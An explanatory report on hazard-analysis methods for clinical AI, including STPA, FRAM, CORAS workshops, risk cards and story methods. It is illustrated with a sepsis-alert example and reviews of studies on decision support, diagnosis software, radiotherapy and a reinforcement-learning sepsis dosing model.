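Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA from the idea that safety is a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, gives commands to a process, receives feedback, and acts on its current picture of the process. According to Leveson's *STPA Handbook*, accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded during descent. The vibration produced a false touchdown signal, so the computer switched off the thrusters and the lander crashed.

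The group first agrees on the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. For the sepsis tool, the main loss is a patient's death or serious injury. Thomas and colleagues also counted staff burnout as a loss, which would make sense here because of the false alerts. One hazard is that a patient developing sepsis goes more than an hour without a clinician's assessment. The group can restate this hazard as a design constraint that requires a clinician to assess every such patient within the hour.

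The choice of losses affects how much work follows. Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, advise listing only losses that are unacceptable, not those that are just undesirable. They had included mental distress among the hazards in their study of a radiotherapy machine, so even minor problems that might upset someone qualified for analysis.

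The group then draws the control structure, which consists of the controllers, with arrows down for commands and arrows up for feedback. The table gives a simple version for the sepsis tool.

| Controller | Command | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital IT team | Sets the alert threshold | Complaints about false alerts |
| Sepsis tool | Sends alerts to the nurse | Readings and blood results, once an hour |
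| Nurse | Checks the patient, calls a doctor | The patient's appearance, the readings and the score |
| Doctor | Orders antibiotics | The nurse's account, test results |

The first row shows a weakness that is easy to miss in a chain of causes. Nurses complain about false alerts, but when the system misses a patient, there is no alert to prompt a complaint. An IT team that receives only these complaints would tend to keep raising the alert threshold.

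**Unsafe control actions.** The group next asks in what circumstances each command would be unsafe. STPA provides four prompts, which the table applies to the alert.

| How the action is unsafe | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Not given | The tool sends no alert when a patient is developing sepsis and the lactate result is late |
| Given when it should not be | The tool sends an alert about a patient already on antibiotics for sepsis while the nurse is with someone sicker |
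| Wrong time or order | The tool sends an alert 55 minutes after the nurse enters abnormal readings, because it runs only once an hour |
| Wrong duration | The handset stops sounding before the nurse, who is washing a patient, can reach it |

Thomas and colleagues write each entry in four parts: the controller, the type of error, the action and the context. The context matters most because sending no alert is safe when the patient is well. The errors in the last three rows of the table could still occur even if the model recognised sepsis perfectly.

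Duration applies only to actions that continue for a while. *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Kim, 2025) marks it as not applicable to updating a rule. Alerts do have a duration, and Thomas and colleagues list alerts that stop before anyone can acknowledge them and alerts that continue after someone has acknowledged them.

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the group asks why each unsafe action might happen, and why a correct command might have no effect. Thomas and colleagues use four classes of explanation. For a septic patient whom nobody comes to see, these could be:

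- **Controller:** The tool has the right readings but still computes a low score.
- **Feedback:** A reading is late or wrong, so the tool scores an out-of-date picture of the patient.
- **Command path:** The tool sends the alert, but the message service loses it.
- **Controlled process:** The alert arrives, but the nurse is at a cardiac arrest and nobody is covering her bay.

Kim works through a case with no failure. A rule alerts clinicians when a patient on a certain drug is due for a laboratory test, but the drug's code changes in the health record and the IT team doesn't update the rule. The team may think another group has already done it, or may be under orders to freeze all changes. Once the alerts stop, the team may take this to mean the rule is working.

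Some accounts add a fifth step, writing safety requirements, as does *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to reinforcement learning.

STPA doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is or how much harm it would do, which Hindmarsh and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A group using it could notice that a low score reassures nurses, but couldn't use it to estimate how many more patients are treated late each month as a result (0.8 in the invented CORAS example), so a hospital that can afford only one remedy needs another way to choose.

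### FRAM and the night shift

FRAM starts from what people do, whoever is in command. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, introduced it in 2004, and researchers have since applied it to an AI-controlled infusion pump, among other systems. A FRAM diagram shows each activity as a hexagon, with one corner for each of six aspects. For "nurse assesses the patient", these could be:

- **Input**, which starts the activity: the alert
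- **Output**, which the activity produces: a decision on whether to call a doctor
- **Precondition**, which must be true first: the nurse has taken over the bay from the previous shift
- **Resource**, which the activity needs: a working handset and ten free minutes
- **Control**, which guides it: the ward's sepsis policy
- **Time**, which limits it: 30 minutes from the alert

Lines connect the output of one activity to a corner of another. The group then asks how each output normally varies, especially in timing and precision, and how that variation affects the activities that depend on it.

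Suppose the hospital expects nurses to enter readings at the bedside by 02:50, in time for the tool's 03:00 run. The ward has twenty patients and one working computer trolley, so the night nurse writes the readings on paper and types them all in at 03:05. She is 15 minutes late, but the tool doesn't use the readings until 04:00, so the alert comes an hour late. If the doctor on call went into the operating theatre at 03:45, the patient waits even longer. The nurse, the tool and the doctor may do the same on most nights without anyone coming to harm. Hollnagel used the term "functional resonance" for ordinary variations that reinforce each other in this way.

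Safety researchers call the hospital's version "work as imagined" and the nurse's version "work as done". Having the tool compute a new score whenever readings arrive would be better than banning the paper notes, because without them the nurse would have to push the only trolley from bed to bed, and some readings might arrive even later. An STPA group could find the same delay under "wrong time or order", but a group using FRAM also asks why the nurse uses paper, so is less likely to remove something that helps her cope.

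A FRAM diagram is only as realistic as the accounts that go into it. If only managers and developers attend the workshop, they will probably draw the work as hospital policy describes it, and nothing in the notation will show where that differs from actual practice. The method also doesn't produce a ranked list of problems, and a diagram with twenty activities is hard to read.

### Decision support at the VA

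The weight update rule comes from an STPA of the VA's decision support, which runs on a commercial health record system. The VA has about 4,000 rules, and three or four people manage them. Engineers from MIT led the analysis with support from the company Synensys. They drew many of their scenarios from interviews with experts, including members of the VA's health IT team, and don't describe a joint workshop.

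Their appendix lists about 120 unsafe control actions. Nearly half belong to the health IT team, and only about a fifth belong to clinicians. This partly reflects the analysts' decision to focus on the IT team, but it also shows that problems can start far from the bedside. For example, the team usually learns that a rule is broken only when a clinician chooses to report it. The logs that might explain the problem disappear after 30 days. About a third of the rules come from the software vendor, and some are several versions out of date.

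The VA also has data on how clinicians respond to alerts, but nobody is responsible for using that data. Clinicians appear to override about 90% of alerts. However, the count includes notices whose only button is "OK", so it doesn't show how often clinicians reject advice they could have followed.

Thomas and colleagues mainly recommend making somebody responsible for each rule after it goes live. That person would check whether clinical guidelines had changed, whether the rule still helped, and whether it had unintended effects. A hospital with a sepsis model would probably need such a person too, because the model could become less accurate as its patient population changed.

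The report gives good reasons to take these weaknesses seriously, but it doesn't measure how often they harm patients or whether the recommendations work. Leveson and Thomas, who co-wrote the report, also wrote the STPA handbook, so they are not neutral judges of the method.

### Computer-aided diagnosis without clinicians

A study from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems is closer to clinical AI. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied STPA to software that gives a clinician a diagnosis and an explanation for it. They identified five hazards:

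- The clinician relies too heavily on the system.
- The clinician is too reluctant to use its advice.
- The explanations are inconsistent or unclear.
- Communication between clinician and system breaks down.
- The clinician's understanding doesn't match the system's output.

Turning these hazards into constraints doesn't always help a designer. The first hazard becomes a rule that the clinician must not rely too heavily on the system, which gives the designer nothing to build.

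The later steps are more useful. The researchers found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios, and derived six guidelines from the analysis. Under these guidelines, the system should explain its diagnoses clearly, show its status and confidence, and give further explanation on request. It should also encourage clinicians to question its advice without dismissing it, point out when explanations disagree, and avoid overloading clinicians with information. The researchers applied the guidelines in a prototype screen.

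They then tested whether disagreement between explanations could serve as a warning, using 40 images of moles and melanomas and a neural network called AlexNet. Two of the explanation methods highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the diagnosis. The researchers measured agreement as the area both methods highlighted divided by the area at least one highlighted. The average was 0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Another pair of methods, which score the influence of visual concepts instead of areas, agreed better, with an average similarity of 0.70.

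Hagiwara and colleagues treat a score of 0.4 or less as low agreement that may call for a warning. Scores on the first measure average 0.13 with a variance of 0.01, so the great majority of images must fall below 0.4. In the paper's example, a score of 0.363 prompts a clinician to look again at an unusual mole, but that score is nearly three times the average. A warning based on this measure would appear for almost every patient, and clinicians might learn to ignore it, as nurses do with false sepsis alerts.

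The study also doesn't show that the diagnosis is more often wrong when the explanations disagree. The researchers found that many cases with low agreement had ambiguous or complex patterns, but they did not report error rates. They acknowledge that several methods can agree on a wrong answer, and that disagreement doesn't prove a diagnosis wrong.

The paper does not report that any clinicians took part in the hazard analysis or the test. The researchers plan user studies, but for now the hazards and guidelines are based on engineers' expectations of how clinicians will behave.

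The analysis also excluded data quality, algorithmic failures and the imaging equipment by design. It lists a misleading diagnosis among the unsafe actions but doesn't investigate which patients are most likely to receive one. For example, it wouldn't cover whether the model had been trained on too few images of dark skin.

### Two analyses of adaptive radiotherapy

Hospital staff played a larger part in two recent studies of adaptive radiotherapy, which adjusts treatment to the patient's anatomy or movement on the day. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) examined the Ethos system, which staff at Massachusetts General Hospital use to scan the patient during the session and make a new treatment plan from the image. Four physicists, a physics resident and two dosimetrists (who plan radiation doses)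 carried out the analysis, and doctors and radiation therapists commented on the results.

The team met for an hour a month for a year and worked between meetings. They found 496 unsafe actions and concentrated on the 239 that existing checks would not have caught. Most of the unsafe actions came from interactions between staff and the system rather than system failures. For example, a therapist might not know where to enter instructions for positioning the patient. The causes the team listed most often were distraction or omission (20.1%), rushing (17.2%) and poor training (15.9%). These percentages show how often the team thought of each cause, not how often it led to an error.

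The hospital introduced special training, a team meeting before each treatment and a review by another physicist afterwards. Treatments had already started during the study, so the team couldn't measure whether the changes reduced errors. The team saw no unsafe action missing from its list in more than 600 treatment sessions. This is encouraging, but the list was still growing during the first year of those sessions.

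Hindmarsh and colleagues studied Radixact Synchrony, which tracks a tumour's movement during treatment and adjusts the beam. Four medical physicists with experience of hazard analysis did most of the modelling. Two physicists and two radiation therapists from a large public hospital helped set the aims, reviewed the model and helped design remedies. Other staff joined when needed.

The analysis produced 595 scenarios, too many to pursue, so the hospital team rated how interesting each one was and selected 61. They gave priority to scenarios that were new, hard to fix or not covered by existing checks. In several of the 61, a therapist used the default tracking settings for a patient who needed different ones, perhaps because a colleague had recorded the right settings in the wrong place. The team planned clearer guidance and a better way to record the settings. Tracking was the reason for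 the study, but more than half of the selected scenarios concerned other parts of the treatment process. The researchers admit that recent experience influenced the ratings, so another hospital might choose different scenarios.

They estimate that an experienced team would need 200 to 250 person-hours for a similar analysis. Split among eight people, that is 25 to 31 hours each, so a one-day workshop could cover only part of the analysis.

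None of these four teams reports including patients. A University of York project included them in its work on a robot that supports people with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes how patient representatives, clinicians and roboticists defined the workflow together. The researchers then used STPA and guide words such as "early", "late" and "omission". Many of the hazards they found came from poor timing or from someone misreading the robot's state. The robot is a prototype and does not advise on diagnosis.

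### Which systems contained a learned component?

Of the four main systems, only the skin-image software clearly both has a learned component and advises clinicians. Ethos probably has a learned component too, since Foote and colleagues cite earlier studies that call its workflow "AI-driven", but they don't analyse how that component behaves on different patients. Hindmarsh and colleagues treat the vendor's algorithms as black boxes and don't say whether any part of them learned from data.

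| System | Control actions | Unsafe control actions | Learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA decision support | 25 | About 120 | None described; the rules are written by people |
| Skin-image diagnosis | 5 | 12 | Yes, but its failures were outside the analysis |
| Ethos radiotherapy | 119 | 496 | Probably, but not analysed separately |
| Radixact Synchrony | 21 | 108 | Not stated |

The number of unsafe actions found is a poor measure of how dangerous a system is. The Ethos team found more than four times as many as the Synchrony team, but it also divided the work into nearly six times as many control actions. Ethos therefore had 4.2 unsafe actions per control action, and Synchrony had 5.1. Hindmarsh and colleagues warn against comparing such studies directly because each team decides how much detail to include in its diagram.

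## How is the model drawn out of clinicians and other stakeholders?

A workshop leader first agrees with the participants on what the system is and what they want to protect. The leader then asks what could go wrong, how likely it is and what to change, while a second person draws the answers where everyone can see them. CORAS divides this process into seven steps, three of which den Braber and colleagues run as workshops.

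| Step | Form | What the group produces | Who must attend from the client's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | Meeting | Goals and a rough scope | Decision makers |
| 2. High-level analysis | Meeting | A shared picture of the system, a list of assets, first worries | Decision makers, technical experts |
| 3. Approval | Meeting or email | Final scope, scales, limits of acceptable risk | Decision makers, technical experts |
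| 4. Risk identification | Workshop | Threat diagrams | Technical experts, users |
| 5. Risk estimation | Workshop | Likelihoods and consequences | All three groups |
| 6. Risk evaluation | Meeting, or part of step 7 | A list of risks that need treatment | Decision makers, or everyone if part of step 7 |
| 7. Treatment | Usually a workshop | Changes, with their costs and benefits | All three groups |

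CORAS makes attendance optional in the first three steps for "users", who in a clinical system are mainly nurses and doctors. By the end of the third step, the client has fixed the scope and decided how much risk is acceptable. With the sepsis alert, a hospital could leave the handsets out of the analysis before any nurse had spoken, so at least one nurse should attend from the start.

### Agreeing on the scope

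In the telemedicine example, a GP attends the first meeting. The ministry's representative worries most about the privacy and accuracy of health records, while the GP cares most about patients' health and a service that works. The IT manager explains that an earlier analysis already covered access to the record database, so the ministry's representative leaves it out. In a real project, somebody should ask to see that analysis, because the IT manager has helped exclude a component they are responsible for. Step 3 is the place to write down such assumptions, because the client has to approve them.

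A scope for the sepsis tool might run from when a nurse takes a reading to when a doctor orders antibiotics, on one ward, by day and by night. The group also has to choose which losses count. The Norwegian Directorate of Health advises organisations to consider patient safety, staff competence, overuse of services, discrimination and privacy, among other things, before they choose an AI system. It warns that discrimination can be hard to detect without the necessary data. A group that puts discrimination in scope should therefore ask the manufacturer, before the first workshop, for results broken down by patient group.

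Some facilitators start by asking participants which values they want to protect, rather than what worries them. ZHAW's *Translating Ethical Principles to Practical Risk Management in Health-oriented AI-systems* describes one such workshop, which the Swiss university of applied sciences ran in September 2025, using the European Union's ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI as the starting list of values. The organisers report that participants said the session made them consider aspects they would otherwise have missed, but this doesn't show whether starting from values finds more hazards than asking a nurse what worries her.

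### Who needs to attend

The reason for using a mixed group is that people with different backgrounds view a system differently, so together they find more risks than a uniform group would. This is the main idea behind structured brainstorming in CORAS, though den Braber and colleagues assert it without testing it. The table illustrates the idea with invented examples for the sepsis tool.

| Role | What this person knows | What the group might miss without them |
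|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | What staff do on a busy night | Readings written on paper and typed in after the hourly run |
| Doctor | Which findings change treatment, and who is free to come | An alert that reaches nobody who can prescribe |
| Data scientist | Which patients the training data came from | The absence of dialysis patients |
| Hospital IT staff | How results reach the tool, and what an update can break | A new laboratory code that cuts lactate out of the score |
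| Clinical safety officer | Past incidents and existing controls | A proposed control that already failed last year |
| Patient or relative | What happens when they ask for help | A daughter who reports that her mother is confused, and whom staff reassure because the score is low |

The nurse and the data scientist are the hardest participants to replace. A hospital can look up past incidents and laboratory codes, but it may have no record of the paper notes, and only the manufacturer may know who was in the training data. The group also needs someone who can approve spending, or it may propose changes that none of its members has the authority to make.

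A workshop without such people can still show that a method is practical. *EHAZOP* (2024), for example, adapts HAZOP to ethical hazards and describes a trial on a humanoid robot for assisting people. The participants were the paper's five authors, who had expertise in architecture, narrative analysis, ethics and robotics. They could find out whether the discussion ran smoothly, but not what someone who depended on the robot would have said.

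If no patient can come, role play is a partial substitute. In a story-writing workshop on AI in health care at Lancaster University, some writers had to imagine having a chronic condition or looking after a friend following surgery. Role play may remind developers to consider patients' relatives, but developers can only give an imagined patient thoughts they already have themselves.

Lay participants don't need technical training if they have something concrete to discuss. The Norwegian Board of Technology built a citizen workshop on AI in public services around three short case stories, one about a digital companion for pregnant women. Participants talked in five groups, each with a moderator.

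### Agreeing on a picture of the system

Before asking about risks, the leader checks that everyone has the same system in mind. In the telemedicine example, the IT manager sketches the network at the first meeting and the GP describes how she uses it. The analysts turn these accounts into three diagrams, one of the main concepts, one of the physical connections, and one of the GP's and the cardiologist's activities side by side. At the second meeting, the participants correct errors in the diagrams.

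For the sepsis tool, the activity diagram would have columns for the nurse, the tool and the doctor. The first version would probably leave out the night nurse's paper notes. She can mention them more easily while the group is correcting a diagram than after someone has labelled late entry a threat.

A short brainstorm follows, and the secretary records the first threats and vulnerabilities in a table. The telemedicine table has only seven rows, but the analysts use it to decide where to begin and to draft the first threat diagrams.

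In step 3, the client sets the scales. Each asset can have its own consequence scale. For health records, "major" means an incident affects 100 to 1,000 of them. A sepsis group would need a scale for patients, perhaps running from an extra blood test to death. The client also marks which combinations of likelihood and consequence are acceptable. In the telemedicine example, a "major" consequence is acceptable if it is "rare", but the group must consider treatments if it is "unlikely", one level higher. Whether a risk gets any further attention can therefore depend on one disputed estimate.

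### Collecting ideas, alone and then together

In the first workshop, the leader walks the group through the picture of the system and asks at each point what could go wrong. The secretary displays the draft diagrams and adds to them as people speak. If the discussion moves too fast, she can take notes or record the session and finish the diagrams afterwards.

Drawing in front of the group lets people object to a box while they still remember why it is there. One draft in the telemedicine example has a single threat called "employee". The participants replace it with two, the GP and the IT staff, who make different mistakes. The IT staff admit that they keep access controls loose because they can't wait for an authorised person during an emergency update. As a result, people without the right skills sometimes make critical changes. An official description of the system would probably omit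 this, and the staff might not have volunteered it if the leader had started by asking who was breaking the rules.

Many facilitators add a few minutes of silent, individual writing before the discussion so that the first speaker doesn't set the subject for the whole room. Small groups can also get more people talking. The facilitation instructions in *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), a workbook for project teams, give each small group a different ethical principle and 20 minutes to apply it to a case. Each group then has two minutes to report back, and a co-facilitator takes notes on the full discussion. A sepsis workshop could instead divide the work by stage of care, with one group following the blood sample and another following the alert.

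Cards can also help start a discussion. In the workshops that *The Moral-IT Deck* (2020) describes, groups named their technology, wrote down its main ethical risk, and chose the five cards they thought were most closely related to that risk. The limit of five forces groups to prioritise, but may also lead them to spend the session elaborating on their first idea.

### Six trials with risk cards

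*A Lot Less Likely Than I Thought*, by Weir, Dyson and Prince, gives the most detailed account of what happens in such sessions. They tried a workshop of up to three hours with six groups, 26 people in all. It covered the security and privacy of health software, such as an app for patients, rather than AI. Most participants were developers, entrepreneurs or managers, and the researchers list no clinicians.

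Each card contained a short story about an incident, along with its likelihood. In one, political activists hijack connected devices to attack other organisations, which happens to about one company in 1,000 each year. Participants spent about half an hour agreeing on what counted as a low, medium or high loss. They then spent one to two hours going through the cards and writing down similar risks to their own product. They spent the final half hour on how to keep using the method.

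The likelihoods were hard to obtain because companies rarely publish such figures. Weir and colleagues combined a government survey that included more than 400 health organisations with incidents reported to the UK's data protection regulator. Only about 2% of organisations that suffered losses had reported them to the regulator, so the researchers scaled up the reported numbers. They also assumed that all the risks in a category were equally likely. They call the calculations "doubtful" and rounded every result to 10%, 1% or 0.1% a year.

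The first two trials led to several changes:

- Participants treated the cards as a complete list, and one asked about risks unique to their own project. In later sessions, everyone wrote down their own ideas for each card before the discussion.
- A participant joked about living long enough to see an event that happens "once in 500 years". The cards now stated how many companies a year would suffer the incident.
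- Some people hardly spoke, so the leader encouraged participants to take turns reading the stories aloud.

Five of the six groups produced a list of risks. The sixth, a supplier to the NHS, found no risks it didn't already know about. Most of the 19 survey respondents said they had discovered something new, and the story cards were the most common subject of praise. However, the workshop was free and the researchers were in the room while people filled in the survey. Most groups made no commitment to repeat the exercise. The researchers also could not check whether the groups had assessed their risks correctly.

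A hospital could borrow the format, but it would need different scales and figures. Participants rated losses in money, and one objected that in medicine the impact is "actually the loss of life". A hospital could estimate likelihoods from its own incident reports, but these would probably be incomplete too, particularly for patients the tool missed.

### Stories about work and stories about the future

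*Ethical Risk Assessment of AI in Practice Methodology* (Murashova, Lindblom and colleagues, 2025) describes the first phase of the Norwegian ENACT project, in which public and private organisations helped to develop a method for assessing the ethical risks of AI. The project combined CORAS with the Story Dialog Method, which comes from health promotion. One person tells a story from their own work, and the group discusses what happened, why, what it means and what to do about it. With the sepsis tool, a nurse might describe a night when she trusted a low score. Her story would supply several boxes for the diagram in the right order, including the reason she was too busy to look again.

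*Ethical risk assessment of AI in practice* (Murashova, Bergsjø and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a three-step assessment. The researchers developed and tested its format, structure, scope and support tools with their partners. They drew three lessons from the process and concluded that such an assessment is feasible. They also discuss the difficulty of working across sectors, the need for flexibility, and power relationships. The assessment is qualitative, so a hospital that wanted to estimate the number of delayed treatments would need to add that calculation itself.

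It is less clear how much ENACT has to do with health care. The Research Council of Norway lists health among the fields covered, but names no health organisation as a partner. The partners it names are the welfare agency NAV, the bank DNB, the postal service, the training company Hypatia Learning and three research institutions. The health partner appears to be Medsensio, a health technology company, which announced in a press release, *Funding Granted for Ethical AI*, that it would test the method. This plan is not evidence that the method worked on a clinical tool, and a software company would not have a night nurse's knowledge of the ward.

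A separate project does have hospitals among its partners. Poļaka's *RISK-AI* lists Odense University Hospital and the Norwegian hospital trust Vestre Viken, which will supply a use case. The project will study clinical, social and organisational risks that people in health care may not recognise, according to NordForsk's *Responsible Innovation and Social Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence (RISK-AI)*. It runs from 2026 to 2028, so its results are still some way off.

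One controlled experiment has tested whether stories help people think of more kinds of harm. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, randomly divided 45 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, into three groups. Everyone attended a tutorial and then filled in a form about the uses, benefits and possible harms of an AI health product. One group received nothing else. Another read two short stories before filling in the form, one in which the product helped someone and one in which it caused harm. The third watched experts simulated by a language model discuss such stories, and could join in.

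The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types of harm and measured how evenly they were spread, using Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that belong to type *i*. *H* would be 0 if every answer concerned the same type of harm, and about 4.09 if the answers were spread equally over all 17 types. Raising 2 to the power *H* gives a more intuitive figure, the number of equally common types that would produce the same entropy.

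| Group | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common types |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorial only | 2.329 | 5.0 |
| Read the stories | 2.927 | 7.6 |
| Discussed the stories with simulated experts | 3.701 | 13.0 |

In the tutorial-only group, 79.1% of answers concerned three types of harm: worse health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy. Some types, including cultural harms and technology-facilitated violence, appeared only in the discussion group.

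The differences are large, but entropy measures the variety of the answers, not their importance. If half the entries in a sepsis workshop concern late treatment because that is the main danger, replacing some of them with political harms would raise the entropy without making any patient safer. The two people who classified the answers also agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement). In addition, both story groups saw five extra slides about using stories to think about harm.

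Participants may also have repeated harms they had just read about. One mentioned the "masking of feelings", and the researchers' sample of story material includes a stress-detection app that flags "possible emotional masking". A workshop leader could avoid this by collecting everyone's own ideas before reading out a story.

Zhao and colleagues used consumer products, such as a tool that estimates carbohydrates from photographs of meals, and say they have not tested the approach on clinical decision support. A nurse who has seen many things go wrong might gain less from an invented story than a computer science student would.

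### Estimates, treatments and absent colleagues

Participants add numerical estimates in the second workshop. If they can't estimate a likelihood, the leader may suggest one from incident statistics or experience. The group also has to decide whether to estimate the most likely value or the worst case. The telemedicine participants chose the most likely value because they thought it would give a more realistic picture. For the sepsis tool, the most likely result of late antibiotics might be a longer hospital stay, while the worst is death. If the nurse rates one and the doctor rates the other, they will seem to disagree about the danger only because they rated different outcomes.

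After seeing the results, participants can adjust the estimates and the limits of acceptable risk. This lets them correct a figure that looks wrong, but a team under pressure to launch could also use it to classify an inconvenient risk as acceptable. The secretary can make such misuse harder by recording the old value, the new value and the reason for each change.

In the treatment workshop, the group compares the benefits and drawbacks of possible changes. Clinicians need to attend this workshop too, because a developer may underestimate how much time a change would take. For example, a five-minute bedside check would take a night nurse with twenty patients an hour and forty minutes.

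Some of the people who know most will be asleep or on duty during all three workshops, so someone has to take the diagram to them. The easiest way is to describe each route in a sentence or two, as CORAS allows, and ask whether it has happened on their shift, what usually stops it, and what is missing from the diagram. Both radiotherapy teams that used STPA relied on this kind of review. A review takes less clinical time than a workshop, but people are probably better at correcting what they are shown than at noticing omissions. The question about what is missing therefore deserves a conversation, even a short one at shift handover.

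### Rank, first ideas and hidden disagreement

The card trials provide some evidence on how rank affects a discussion, but they did not include clinicians. The remedies for the other problems come mostly from facilitators' experience and common sense.

Differences in rank can keep participants from speaking up. In one of the later card trials, at a start-up making a mental health app, the developers let the product owner lead the discussion, and the group did not fully explore some technical points. The workshop leader had encouraged people to take turns reading the cards aloud, but this did not solve the problem. In a hospital, a junior nurse may be just as reluctant to contradict a consultant. The workshop leader can collect unsigned notes and read them out, ask junior staff to speak first, or meet the nurses separately beforehand. Unsigned notes offer less protection in a small group,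 where everyone can guess who wrote about the night shift.

Anchoring tends to keep people's estimates close to the first number they hear, and a group's ideas can similarly cluster around the first suggestion. Participants should therefore write down their estimates before anyone speaks and before the leader shows historical figures. The draft diagrams in CORAS save time but create the same problem, because participants can see from them what kind of answer is expected. A leader could show only the picture of the system, collect private notes, and then bring out the drafts and compare them with the notes to find what is missing from either.

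Clinicians have little time for workshops. Even at half a day each, three workshops would take a nurse off the ward for a day and a half. Weir and colleagues aimed for half a day in total because companies had become reluctant to spare staff for longer. CORAS lets people attend only for the scenarios they are needed for, so a night nurse could come for 40 minutes if the hospital paid for cover. But she would then miss the discussion of late blood results and might not get to explain how it connects with her work.

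Developers may defend their product during a workshop. The NHS supplier that found no new risks pointed to two years of continuous audits. It may have been right, since companies with more controls should have fewer gaps, but an overconfident team would have said much the same. The workshop leader can ask when someone last tested each control and what happened. A "premortem", in which everyone assumes that the tool has already harmed a patient and explains how, can also help because developers can describe a weakness without first admitting that the product is unsafe. It is also better if the leader doesn't work for the supplier.

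Recording only the average of a group's estimates can make a disagreement look like consensus. Suppose five people privately estimate what percentage of the patients missed by the sepsis tool the nurses would catch, and they write 70%, 70%, 65%, 45% and 40%. The average is 58%, so 4 missed alerts a month would lead to about 1.7 delayed treatments. But the three high figures might come from day staff and the two low ones from night staff, and both could be right about their own shifts. The group should then draw separate arrows for day and night, and look first for a change that would help at night.

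If the participants still disagree after explaining their reasons, the secretary can record both estimates and who will find out which is closer. A private questionnaire at the end may bring out further doubts. At the Norwegian citizen workshop, every participant filled in a survey as well as joining the group discussion.

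## What have these analyses found in real clinical AI projects?

Hazard analysis has changed the design of two experimental models for treating sepsis. At an NHS hospital, it uncovered a new cause of error in cancer-detection software that regulators had already approved. None of these projects measured whether the changes prevented harm to patients. Small expert teams did most of the work, so the projects are better evidence of what guide words and diagrams can do than of what a mixed group of stakeholders adds.

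### Sudden dose changes in a sepsis model

When a septic patient's blood pressure falls, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The best doses are uncertain, and several research teams have tried to learn them from hospital records using reinforcement learning. This method finds which sequences of doses tend to earn a reward, such as the patient's survival, and produces a rule for choosing doses, called a policy.

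In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) adapted an existing sepsis treatment model and analysed how its advice could harm a patient. The team consisted of two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant. They were probably the paper's five authors, so this was an expert analysis, not a stakeholder workshop. The team included no nurse, although nurses usually adjust the dose at the bedside, according to the paper.

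The team began by drawing the workflow, in which the doctor chooses a dose, sees the model's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. Most advisory systems show their advice first. When the doctor chooses first, researchers can measure how often she changes the dose after seeing the recommendation, which helps them look for automation bias.

The team then applied five guide words to the delivery of vasopressors: omission, commission (doing something unintended), early, late and incorrect. It dropped "early" because researchers were still studying whether earlier treatment helps. The other four produced six hazards, including three from "incorrect": the wrong drug, the wrong dose, and a sudden change from one dose to the next. A sudden change is easy to overlook because each dose may seem reasonable by itself, but a sharp drop in dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp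 rise can disturb the heart's rhythm.

The team worked backwards from the sudden change and listed 19 possible causes. Six arise while a nurse is giving the drug, such as a kinked line. Three concern the doctor's decision, such as accepting a sharp change because the model recommended it. Five come from the model's design and training, and five from its input data, such as a value in the wrong unit.

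Two linked bow-tie diagrams show how these causes fit together. The first has the model's recommendation of a sharp change in the middle and the five design and training causes on the left. The second shows that recommendation as one of several causes of a sudden change that reaches the patient. Its existing barriers include the pump's alarm and a nurse who refers a worrying dose back to the doctor.

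The team wrote requirements to address the five design and training causes. The main one is that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". The model chooses among five dose levels, whose medians run from 0 to 0.786 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. To test the requirement, the team counted changes of more than 0.75 in one step, which it treated as dangerous, in 2,160 patients whose records it had kept out of the training data.

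| Who chose the doses | Patients with a large jump | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, as recorded | 60 | 3% |
| Original model | 756 | 35% |
| Modified model | 170 | 8% |

After seeing the original model's result, the team made two changes. It gave the model a new input, the change from the previous dose, and added a penalty during training:

λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty, weighted by λ, is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows beyond that. The number of patients with a large jump fell by 77.5%.

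Jia and colleagues consider the requirement met. This is generous, because the modified model still makes large jumps for nearly three times as many patients as clinicians do. The requirement doesn't define "close", so no result could clearly fail it. The limit of 0.75 also excludes some jumps that seem large. Using the medians, a jump from the second-lowest level to the highest is 0.786 − 0.04 = 0.746, which the team would count as a small or medium change. A team can avoid arguments about such results by agreeing on the limit and the pass mark before running the test.

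The researchers then assembled a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Theirs is a tree of claims. The top claim is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors for sepsis is under control. Narrower claims support it, and the lowest ones rest on evidence such as the count of large jumps. The researchers mark the branches for fluids and the other five vasopressor hazards as unfinished, so the case covers only one hazard in detail.

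The tree lets a reader check whether each piece of evidence supports its claim, and one piece does not. The researchers count "interpretability" as a barrier that helps the doctor make an informed decision, and their evidence is a ranking of the patient characteristics that most influence the model's advice. But the ranking concerns whether the model recommends a vasopressor, not what dose it recommends, so it would not help a doctor recognise a sudden jump in dose.

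### The AI Clinician and four dangerous decisions

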